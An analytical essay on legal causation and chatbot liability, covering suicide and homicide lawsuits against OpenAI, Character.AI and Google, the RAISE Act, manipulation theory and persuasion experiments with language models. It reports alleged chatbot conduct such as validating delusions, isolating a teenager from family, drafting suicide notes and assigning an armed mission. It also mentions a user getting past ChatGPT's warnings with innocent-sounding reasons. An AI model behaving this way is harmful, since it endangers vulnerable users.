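If an adult persuades a six-year-old to drop a stone from a bridge onto a car, many legal systems treat the adult as if he had dropped it himself, because the child is too young to be held responsible. A 16-year-old is a harder case because he can understand what death is and still be much worse than an adult at resisting pressure or recognizing that a crisis will pass.

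A decision based on false information can be free but uninformed. Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much medicine to give his daughter, and the answer is ten times too high. He gives her that dose deliberately, but he does not know it will hurt her, so his act does not break the chain between the chatbot's answer and her injury. A court might still reduce the damages if he should have read the label.

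Cases involving delusions are harder. A man who wrongly believes that his mother is plotting to kill him may plan her killing carefully but be wrong about the one thing that seems to him to justify it. A suit against OpenAI alleges something similar about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself.

Even if such a man did not act freely, the chatbot company is not necessarily responsible. He might have been just as ill without the chatbot. Without premise 2, the company loses one defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the death.

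### When the act is a suicide

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, considered a suicide in Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008). Thomas Corr worked in a vehicle factory, where a malfunctioning machine struck him on the head in 1996 and cut off most of one ear. He developed severe depression and killed himself almost six years later. His employer accepted liability for the accident but argued that the suicide was Corr's own act and had broken the chain of causes.

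The judges held that Corr's suicide did not break the chain of causes. Lord Bingham explained that the rule about intervening acts exists because it would be unfair to make a defendant pay for harm that came from a voluntary, informed decision by an adult of sound mind. Corr's suicide was not such a decision, because the depression that followed the accident had impaired his capacity to choose. The judges also considered whether the capacity he still had could justify lower damages. Such a reduction lets a court treat freedom as a matter of degree, instead of deciding that a choice either breaks the chain or makes no difference.

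The same court went further in an earlier case, decided in 1999, about a man who killed himself in a police cell. A doctor had found that he had no mental disorder, but the police knew he was a suicide risk and had a duty to protect him. The judges held that his choice did not break the chain of causes, because a duty to prevent suicide would be pointless if the suicide always excused the police. However, they halved the damages.

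California's rule is stricter towards plaintiffs. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), an appeals court held that when a defendant's negligence leads to a suicide, the chain of causes breaks if the person understood what they were doing and could control the impulse. The defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person lacked that understanding or control.

### Raine v. OpenAI

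Adam Raine, a high school student in Southern California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

According to his parents, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began telling it in November that he was having suicidal thoughts. They say that ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively at first, but gave him information about suicide methods from January. He survived several attempts in March and told ChatGPT about them. The parents say that it repeatedly advised him to get help, but allege that it also discouraged him from confiding in his mother, told him that his family did not understand him as it did, and helped him draft a suicide note. Ayanian reports in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*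 that when Adam worried that his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT allegedly replied that this did not mean he owed them his survival.

The parents also allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, instructed the model to assume that users had good intentions, and shortened its safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner. They say that its monitoring software flagged Adam's messages many times and that the company did nothing. If they can prove this, it will help them establish proximate cause, because such safeguards exist to prevent the suicide of vulnerable users.

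OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said that Adam's full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to OpenAI, Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it that people around him ignored his requests for help. The company added that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI service, and had got round ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions.

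OpenAI also argued in the filing that, to the extent that anything caused the death, Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", according to Futurism. The company described his use as unauthorised and unforeseeable, and pointed out that its terms of service prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam, for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

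OpenAI is making several arguments. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts bear on cause in fact, because they suggest that he might have died even without ChatGPT. The referrals to crisis resources support a claim that the company took reasonable care. The misuse argument concerns Adam's own act, and the phrase "in whole or in part" lets OpenAI ask for lower damages if it can't avoid liability altogether.

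Some of these arguments weaken one another. If ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, its software must have detected signs of danger repeatedly, which makes it hard to call his suicide unforeseeable. The terms of service create a similar problem, because a company that bans a use has evidently thought of it. Under California's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer has a complete defence only if the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. The number of referrals also has limited value as evidence of care unless we know what the other replies contained, since a hundred good answers might not make up for a few that discouraged a boy from talking to his mother.

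OpenAI can argue more strongly that Adam's case differs from Thomas Corr's. Corr's employer had caused the injury that led to his depression, whereas Adam, according to OpenAI, was at risk long before he opened an account. Under the rule in Tate v. Canonica, his parents may need to show that ChatGPT left him unable to control a suicidal impulse. They could argue that it deepened his distress and cut him off from people who might have helped, and that the court should judge his self-control by his age. They could also rely on the reasoning in the police-cell case, but first they would have to persuade the court that OpenAI had a duty to protect users from suicide, even though a chatbot company has less control over a user than police officers have over a prisoner.

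No court appears to have decided any of this yet. Ayanian, writing for a law journal at the University of Minnesota, expects the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases to depend on causation and the facts of each case. On 3 February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused the cases until a judge took over the group. One of the 12 concerns the killing of Soelberg's mother, so the same judge may have to consider both suicide and homicide.

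By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and brought up dark ideas he had not asked about. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that ChatGPT had made his son believe that a person with his character was bound to suffer. If the evidence supports this account, it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger originated with the boy.

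A central dispute in the group is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Earlier rulings on social media differ. One California judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge examined the features of several platforms one by one to see which were products, according to the National Law Review. Even if the families win this dispute, they will have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused the deaths.

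Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Like Florida's claim about marketing, their main claim does not depend on who or what caused a particular death.

### New York's deleted rule on "intervening human actors"

A legislature can decide in advance when a person's act relieves an AI developer of responsibility. New York's legislature tried to in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in 2025. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, quotes its rule that harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor" did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless three conditions held.

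The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. In *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, the law firm Baker McKenzie described this as enabling the harm or making it more likely. A model that gave an attacker only information available in a library would probably not have met this condition.

The person's conduct also had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of what the developer did. The word "probable" makes this requirement hard to meet. With one attacker among 50 million users, an attack by any particular user is foreseeable but not probable. Lawyers would have had to argue about whether to judge the probability for one user or for all users together.

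Finally, the developer must have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means, such as a different design or better security. A company that publishes an open-weight model could have argued that it had no way to stop anyone after release. The state could have answered that the company should have tested the model for dangerous abilities before release.

Under this rule, a free and deliberate crime would not automatically have ended the developer's responsibility, so the legislature had rejected premise 1. But the rule would not have covered a shooting or a suicide, because it applied only to "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The harm also had to come from weapons such as biological ones, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention.

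The current law does not contain the rule. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's AI safety law, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill that carried out the compromise, which became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026), repealed and replaced the original provisions.

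The new text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no special test for cases where another person's decision contributes to the harm. It preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible, but doesn't specify when that argument should succeed. It also gives victims no right to sue under the Act and leaves their rights under other laws unchanged. A New York court deciding whether a killer's choice broke the chain of causes will therefore use the ordinary law of negligence.

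The new text does address the defence that information was available elsewhere. The Act mainly concerns "catastrophic risk", the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes risk from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots, so a developer can't rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

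Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of other people, so a chatbot company can argue that a user's own decision broke the chain of causes.

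## Informing, encouraging, manipulating and coercing

Whether a killer's decision was free and informed depends partly on how other people, or a chatbot, influenced it. Some kinds of influence leave the decision entirely his, while others take away much of his control over it.

Suppose Tom is furious with his neighbour and is thinking of burning down the neighbour's shed. His friend Anna informs him if she tells him a fact, such as when the neighbour will be away, and leaves him to decide what to do with it. If Tom then burns down the shed, the arson is wholly his act. Anna did nothing wrong if she was just making conversation, but if she knew what he was planning, she helped him.

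Anna advises Tom if she recommends Saturday night over Friday. An adviser takes on more responsibility than someone who only gives information, because she picks an option and invites the other person to rely on her choice. Anna encourages Tom if she strengthens his will to act without adding much of a reason, for instance by saying "go on, he deserves it". Encouragement may have a large effect on a man who is wavering and none on one who has made up his mind. Tom still decides for himself, but Anna may share the blame through complicity.

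Anna could also persuade Tom with reasons. She might show him that the neighbour has been stealing from him and argue that the police won't help. If what she says is true and Tom thinks it over, the decision is as much his own as any decision can be. But Anna may have contributed more than if she had only encouraged him, because she gave him a motive he didn't have.

If she deceives him, how far that excuses him depends on the lie. If she says that the neighbour wants the shed burnt down and has asked for Tom's help, Tom doesn't know he is doing anything wrong, and she is responsible for the arson. If she says that the neighbour has insulted his wife, Tom still knows that he is committing arson, so the lie excuses very little. Iago tells Othello that his wife is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Iago is guilty of a great deal, but Othello is still a murderer, because even real infidelity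 would not have justified the killing.

Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. Anna would be manipulating Tom if she waited until he was drunk and then reminded him, night after night, that his father would have been ashamed of him for backing down, even if everything she said was true. Tom would still be responsible for the fire, though less so than if he had decided with a clear head. To coerce him, she would have to threaten something so bad that he had no reasonable alternative, such as harm to his daughter. Anna would then bear most of the blame. In England and many US states, however, a threat is no defence to murder.

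These kinds of influence range roughly from those that leave Tom's judgement intact to those that override it, but a kind that interferes more with his judgement doesn't always make Anna more guilty. Telling a known murderer where his victim is hiding is only informing, yet it is far worse than manipulating a friend into joining a gym. Anna's share of the responsibility also depends on what she knew, what she wanted and whether she made a difference.

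### The *Hit Man* manual

In 1993 James Perry murdered an eight-year-old disabled boy, the boy's mother and his nurse in Maryland. The boy's father, who wanted his son's trust fund of nearly $2 million, had hired Perry. Perry followed at least 20 instructions from *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, according to McHugh. Relatives of the victims sued its publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder.

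The book gave Perry information and advice, but he already had a motive, which was the father's money. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 1996 on free-speech grounds, and a federal appeals court revived it the next year. To get an early ruling on the law, Paladin had conceded for the sake of argument that it intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped Perry. The appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that deliberately helps murderers with detailed instructions, even if it has never met them. It indicated that a publisher would have a much stronger defense if it merely foresaw that some readers might misuse a book. Paladin settled for millions of dollars before trial.

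No chatbot company has conceded anything similar. OpenAI can point out that its rules forbid such uses and that novelists ask many of the same questions as killers. A court would therefore find it much harder to conclude that the company wanted to help a murderer.

In other ways a chatbot company has less of an excuse than a publisher. *Hit Man* was the same for every reader, while a chatbot may be answering someone who has just explained why he wants to know. The company can also change its chatbot after release, but a publisher can't rewrite the copies it has sold. In April 2026 ChatGPT answered when McHugh asked how a hired killer might avoid detection, but in July it refused every version of the question. If OpenAI could have made that change earlier and had good reason to, it may be to blame for carelessness in waiting, which is a lesser charge than the one against Paladin.

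### The conviction of Michelle Carter

Conrad Roy, 18, killed himself in Massachusetts in 2014 after his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, 17, had repeatedly urged him to. When he broke off the attempt and told her on the phone that he was having second thoughts, she told him to go through with it. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 and gave her a sentence that included 15 months in custody.

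Carter did not supply the means and was miles away. The judge reasoned that by stopping, Roy had broken the chain of events he had started, and that Carter's instruction caused what followed. The prosecution had to prove only that she recklessly ignored a grave risk to his life, not that she wanted him dead. The state's highest court, which had earlier found evidence that her pressure overwhelmed his willpower, upheld the conviction. The courts thus treated her encouragement as something close to coercion.

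Other courts have given more weight to free speech. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Minnesota struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld a ban on assisting one. Minnesota can apparently still punish someone for giving a particular person instructions, but not for merely telling that person they would be better off dead, so Carter might have had a good defence there.

McHugh reports that Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, cites Carter's conviction as a reason to think the companies' free-speech defence is "really weak". The conviction shows that words alone can be a legal cause of a suicide and that the First Amendment does not always protect such words. But Carter knew Roy, understood that he was dying and could have called for help. Usually nobody at a chatbot company is in that position, unless a reviewer has read the messages.

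A suit over the death of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother from Alabama, describes messages closer to Carter's. Her family alleges that ChatGPT fed her belief that she was a prophet, even after she told it that she had been hospitalised for her mental health and feared she was delusional. When she brought up suicide, it allegedly replied that this was not suicide but holy surrender. OpenAI has denied causing a death in the Raine case, where the parents make similar claims. If Madison's family has quoted the messages accurately, ChatGPT both encouraged her and misdescribed what she was about to do. Because she had told it she might be delusional, OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that she was well placed to weigh its reply.

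### The test for incitement

American law protects much speech that advocates violence. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge on the government. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or other crimes only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and the words are likely to do so. In 1973 the court applied this test to overturn the conviction of an antiwar protester who had said the crowd would take the street later, partly because he was not calling for imminent action.

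Courts have also used the test in civil suits. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The court found that Osbourne had not intended the songs to cause an immediate suicide and that they were unlikely to cause one.

Chatbots would rarely meet the Brandenburg test for incitement. Most of the conversations in the lawsuits lasted for weeks or months, it is doubtful that a model intends anything, and its makers don't want users to attack anybody. If incitement were the only exception to free speech, the First Amendment would protect almost anything a chatbot wrote, if its output counts as speech. But the courts in the *Hit Man* and Carter cases allowed liability for words without finding incitement, so a plaintiff who can't meet the test may still have a case.

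The imminence requirement may also not make sense for chatbots. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic reason for it in 1927, arguing that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is more speech. His argument works only if other people can hear the falsehood and answer it. In a private chat nobody else is listening, and the user may have stopped trusting anyone who would disagree.

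### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, according to the police account in Fortune (2025). He had been talking to ChatGPT for months and had posted some of the conversations on social media.

The two estates sued separately in December. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed suit in a San Francisco state court against OpenAI, Sam Altman, Microsoft, and OpenAI employees and investors, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. This was the first suit to blame OpenAI for a homicide. The bank alleges that ChatGPT kept Soelberg talking for hours, confirmed and magnified each new paranoid belief, and "systematically reframed the people closest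 to him", above all his mother, as enemies. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings, and Microsoft declined to comment immediately, Carrier Management (2025) reports.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a federal lawsuit by Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's own estate. She alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that there were computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. She alleges that it eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him and encouraged him to kill her. She also alleges that OpenAI knew of the risks to mentally ill users and rushed or ignored its safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used.

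If these claims are true, ChatGPT contributed mainly by confirming false beliefs. Its role resembles Iago's, but Othello's belief would not have justified the murder even if true, whereas Soelberg may have believed that he was defending himself. He would then deserve less blame than Othello. Unlike Iago, ChatGPT also had no plan and was simply a model that tends to agree.

Both estates seem to accept that the delusions started with him. The bank writes that ChatGPT accepted every "seed" of his delusional thinking and built it into a universe, and Lyons writes that he was "more than ready to believe" in it. This doesn't defeat their claims, because worsening an illness can cause a death just as starting one can. Lyons asserts that the deaths would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. The conversations he posted are weak evidence of that on their own, since he chose which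 to publish.

In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's suit or put it on hold, arguing that it was too similar to the bank's state court case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April, in a ruling that Daily Journal (2026) calls Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation. Federal courts may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the bank's suit would resolve every issue in Lyons's.

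Seeborg's reason was that the mother's death and the son's raise different questions. A model could encourage delusions in a way that leads to violence against others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known of one risk and not the other, which matters for whether it should have warned users. Seeborg ruled on which court hears what, not on whether ChatGPT caused either death or whether Soelberg acted freely.

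In a more recent suit, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him. OpenAI has contested its liability in the earlier suits over violence. In the Florida State case, it described ChatGPT's replies as facts that anyone could look up. It could not use that defense here if the allegations are true, because ChatGPT would have supplied the woman's motive as well as the plan.

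### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

A suit against Google contains the clearest allegation that a chatbot directed someone towards mass violence, meaning a single attack that could kill several people. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, was going through a divorce and turned to Google's chatbot, Gemini, for comfort and to talk about video games. He used its voice version and came to regard it as his wife, as O'Brien reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (2026). He believed it was conscious and that someone was holding it in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

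Gavalas's father, Joel, alleges that Gemini sent his son on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near the airport and destroy all records and witnesses. In late September 2025 Gavalas drove there with knives and tactical gear to look for a humanoid robot and intercept a truck, which never appeared. He killed himself a few days later, after Gemini had allegedly drafted a suicide note that described his death as joining his wife in another universe. Joel says that two months of conversations turned a vulnerable user into an "armed operative in an imagined war", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

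Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* replies that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, that it told Gavalas clearly it was an AI, and that it referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google adds that its models usually handle such conversations well but are not perfect. The referrals are some evidence of care. The reminder that Gemini was an AI helps Google less than it seems to, because Gavalas apparently believed that his wife was a conscious AI, not a human, and the reminder does not contradict that belief.

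Giving someone a task goes further than encouraging him, because it specifies what to do and where. But orders normally work through authority or fear, and Gavalas had no reason to obey a chatbot unless he believed the story. The alleged influence is therefore mostly deception, and partly an appeal to his attachment to someone he thought was in danger. A model may produce such orders because it is continuing what looks like fiction, and the same words would be harmless to a player who knew it was a game. Much depends on whether the conversation showed that Gavalas had stopped treating it as one. Edelson, who also represents this family, told O'Brien it was unclear whether Google's reviewers ever saw the most alarming exchanges.

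The case comes closer to incitement than most, since the alleged instructions concerned a particular place and an act in the near future. A court applying the Brandenburg test would still need to find that someone intended the violence. The case is weak evidence that a chatbot can cause an attack, because none took place. Gavalas went to the airport armed, but nobody can know what he would have done if a truck and its driver had arrived.

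### Whether coercion requires intent

Edelson told McHugh that what chatbots do to people like Raine is "essentially more like coercion", because validating and intensifying what users write pushes them into doing things they would not otherwise have done. That description is too broad, since good arguments also change what people do. Coercion normally involves a threat, and none of the allegations above includes one.

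Edelson has a better case if coercion can include gradually taking control of someone's life, as abusive partners and cult leaders do. The abuser cuts the victim off from friends and family and becomes the only person whose opinion counts. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT did something similar to their son. Unlike an abuser, a chatbot can't lock a door or take away a user's money, and the user can close the app, although someone who has come to depend on it may find that hard.

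Adam Kunz, the scholar of cults, objects that AI so far lacks the intent that the law requires for coercion. He sees the likeness to cults in the people who build AI. Many of them, he told McHugh, think they are exceptional and not bound by the rules. Even if he is right about them, a developer's arrogance is not evidence that they meant to control any particular user.

The law is less uniform than Kunz suggests. Since 2015 England has had an offence of controlling or coercive behaviour in family and intimate relationships. The prosecution must prove that the behaviour had a serious effect on the victim and that the defendant knew or ought to have known it would, but not that the defendant intended that effect. English courts can also cancel a gift made under "undue influence" without finding that anyone behaved badly. In Allcard v Skinner (1887), a woman had given her property to the head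 of her religious sisterhood. The judges accepted that she had been under undue influence even though the head of the order had acted honestly, and she lost only because she had waited too long to sue. Neither rule covers chatbots, but both show that courts can find that a person's will was overcome without proof that anyone intended it.

In Aristotle's example, a ship's captain in a storm deliberately throws the cargo overboard to save the crew. Nobody blames him for the loss as they would on a calm day, even though the storm has no intentions. How free a person was depends on the pressure he was under and on what he could still understand and do. Intent matters when we ask who else is to blame for the pressure.

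So Edelson and Kunz could both be partly right. A chatbot might leave a user with so little control that his act was no longer fully his own, without coercing him as a kidnapper would. The user would then have some excuse, but the company's blame would still depend on whether it knew, or should have known, how its product was affecting people like him.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Many philosophers think that manipulation has to be intentional. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator considers appropriate. On this view, a man who frightens his sister about a danger he sincerely believes in is not manipulating her, even if he is wrong. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online manipulation in 2019, also treat it as something people do on purpose,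 by secretly exploiting another person's weaknesses. If manipulation did not require intent, then gloomy weather that lowered a man's mood and led him to quit his job would count as manipulation.

Others think this excuses too many people. Kate Manne gives the example of a woman who sends lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which is why she sends them, but she doesn't admit this to herself. Manne holds that she is still manipulating them. Marcia Baron takes a position in between. She thinks a manipulator must be trying to get someone to do something, but need not intend to manipulate them and can simply be reckless about the means.

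These views still assume a mind with motives, even unnoticed ones. Michael Klenk's account is easier to apply to software. He argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator chooses a method because it works and not because it helps the other person see the reasons they have. Training on users' approval fits this fairly well, since it favours replies that people like, whether or not those replies give them good reasons. The fit is not perfect, because developers also reward models for being correct and safe.

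Christian Tarsney defines manipulation and deception without reference to the manipulator's mental states. He proposes that an AI's output is manipulative if it leads people to choices they would not endorse if they were better informed and had time to reflect, and deceptive if it does the same to their beliefs. By this standard, if the estates' allegations are true, ChatGPT deceived Soelberg, since he would hardly have endorsed the belief that his mother was an assassin if he had been well and known the facts. But the standard also covers honest mistakes, such as a chatbot giving a traveller its best estimate of a train time and being wrong, even though there may be nobody to blame.

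Regulators who want to find dangerous products have good reason to prefer a definition like Tarsney's, because they can apply it by looking at what happens to users. The European Union's AI Act goes some way in this direction by banning certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour and that cause significant harm or are likely to. Noggle's side has a point about moral blame, since accusing someone of manipulation normally means accusing them of bad faith. If a chatbot manipulates users only in Tarsney's sense, the case against its developer has to rest on negligence or recklessness, not bad faith.

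### The free-speech defence

The main ruling so far on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the company behind Character.AI in October 2024. Setzer had spent hours talking to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. McHugh reports that the chatbot's last message asked him to "come home". Read alone, the message sounds romantic, but its meaning depends on the conversation before it.

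Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive information, rather than arguing that a chatbot has rights. Eugene Volokh supported this argument with a 1965 Supreme Court case in which Corliss Lamont challenged a law that let the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The court ruled for Lamont because the law interfered with his right to receive the material. This is a good precedent for the company because it didn't matter whether the foreign senders had rights. Volokh also asked who would decide which speech is likely to turn into violence, and warned that restrictions would hinder people with legitimate uses for the technology.

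On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could rely on its users' rights but had not shown that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots with video game characters, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", Legal Newsline reports, but left open the possibility of changing her mind later in the case.

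Conway also distinguished the app's design from the ideas it conveyed. Courts do not usually treat ideas as products, so product liability law does not cover the plot of a novel. But Garcia had complained that the app did not verify users' ages, had no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned such features. The distinction works well for age checks but is harder to apply to human mannerisms, because a chatbot's manner consists largely of the words it produces.

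Critics thought she had got the main point wrong. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that putting words together into intelligible messages is the essence of speech. It said that a model's output carries the expression of both the developer, who chose how to train it, and the user, who steers it. Without protection for output, it warned, a government could decide what chatbots may tell people about any subject, including the government itself. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, also held that the output is speech and warned that ruling otherwise would discourage companies from developing such tools. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, doubted that early wins like Garcia's would last, but thought it possible that such suits would overwhelm the AI industry.

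If ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own expression, as FIRE argues, OpenAI has a harder time saying that nobody there is responsible for them. Volokh's version of the argument avoids this problem because it relies on the listener's rights. It is strongest when a chatbot simply gives information. If a company had to pay whenever a killer used a fact that its chatbot had supplied, it would have to keep that fact from historians, novelists and people afraid of a violent relative.

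The right to receive information gives less protection to messages that urge one distressed person to die. Roy could have claimed a right to receive the messages Carter sent him, but the courts still upheld her conviction. Calling something speech does not always make it protected, either. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Defense Distributed, which publishes computer code for printing guns. McHugh reports that the court rejected the idea that all code is protected because "code is speech", but did not rule out protection for some code.

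No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling before the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. She then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Her ruling is therefore still one trial judge's provisional view, and other courts are free to reject it.

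Google has since raised the defence in the Gavalas case. In July 2026 it argued that nobody can sue over a "hazard" consisting of words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model, or over Google's editorial judgements about when Gemini should refuse to answer, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). The argument about refusals would protect companies more than Volokh's does. If deciding when to refuse is an editorial judgement, so is deciding not to build a safeguard, and a company would never have to pay damages for being careless about its chatbot's words. No court appears to have ruled on Google's motion yet.

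## How strongly language models change what people think and do

A plaintiff has to show that a chatbot's influence was strong enough to matter, whatever the law calls it. A chat log alone isn't enough to establish this, so much of the evidence comes from randomised experiments on volunteers.

Recent experiments leave little doubt that models can persuade people. In the largest set of experiments, almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed more than 700 political issues with 19 models. Replies full of facts and evidence changed opinions most, though they also tended to be less accurate, according to the London School of Economics summary *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. In a study of national elections in 2024 and 2025, researchers told chatbots to argue for one of the two leading candidates. The Spokesman-Review reports that about one in 10 voters in Canada and Poland,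 and one in 25 in the United States, said the conversation had persuaded them to support a candidate they had not supported before.

### Models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade as a sport or for a living. Participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

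The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, but the models beat them by 4.6 points. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

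The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. A model's reply averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader got facts wrong. This bears on whether a user's decision is informed, because a chatbot can give someone many reasons without their being able to tell which are true.

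In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The model increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the researchers asked some of the participants about the same policies again. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversation, donors got another chance to give, and neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

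### Opinions and actions

Persuading someone that a cause is good may not get them to do anything about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether talking to a language model could get people to act, in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). Participants talked to a model for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group discussed something neutral. To sign, participants had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the second experiment, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

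The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, which tested 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between a combination's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, or practically zero. In the second, telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. In an exploratory analysis, opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

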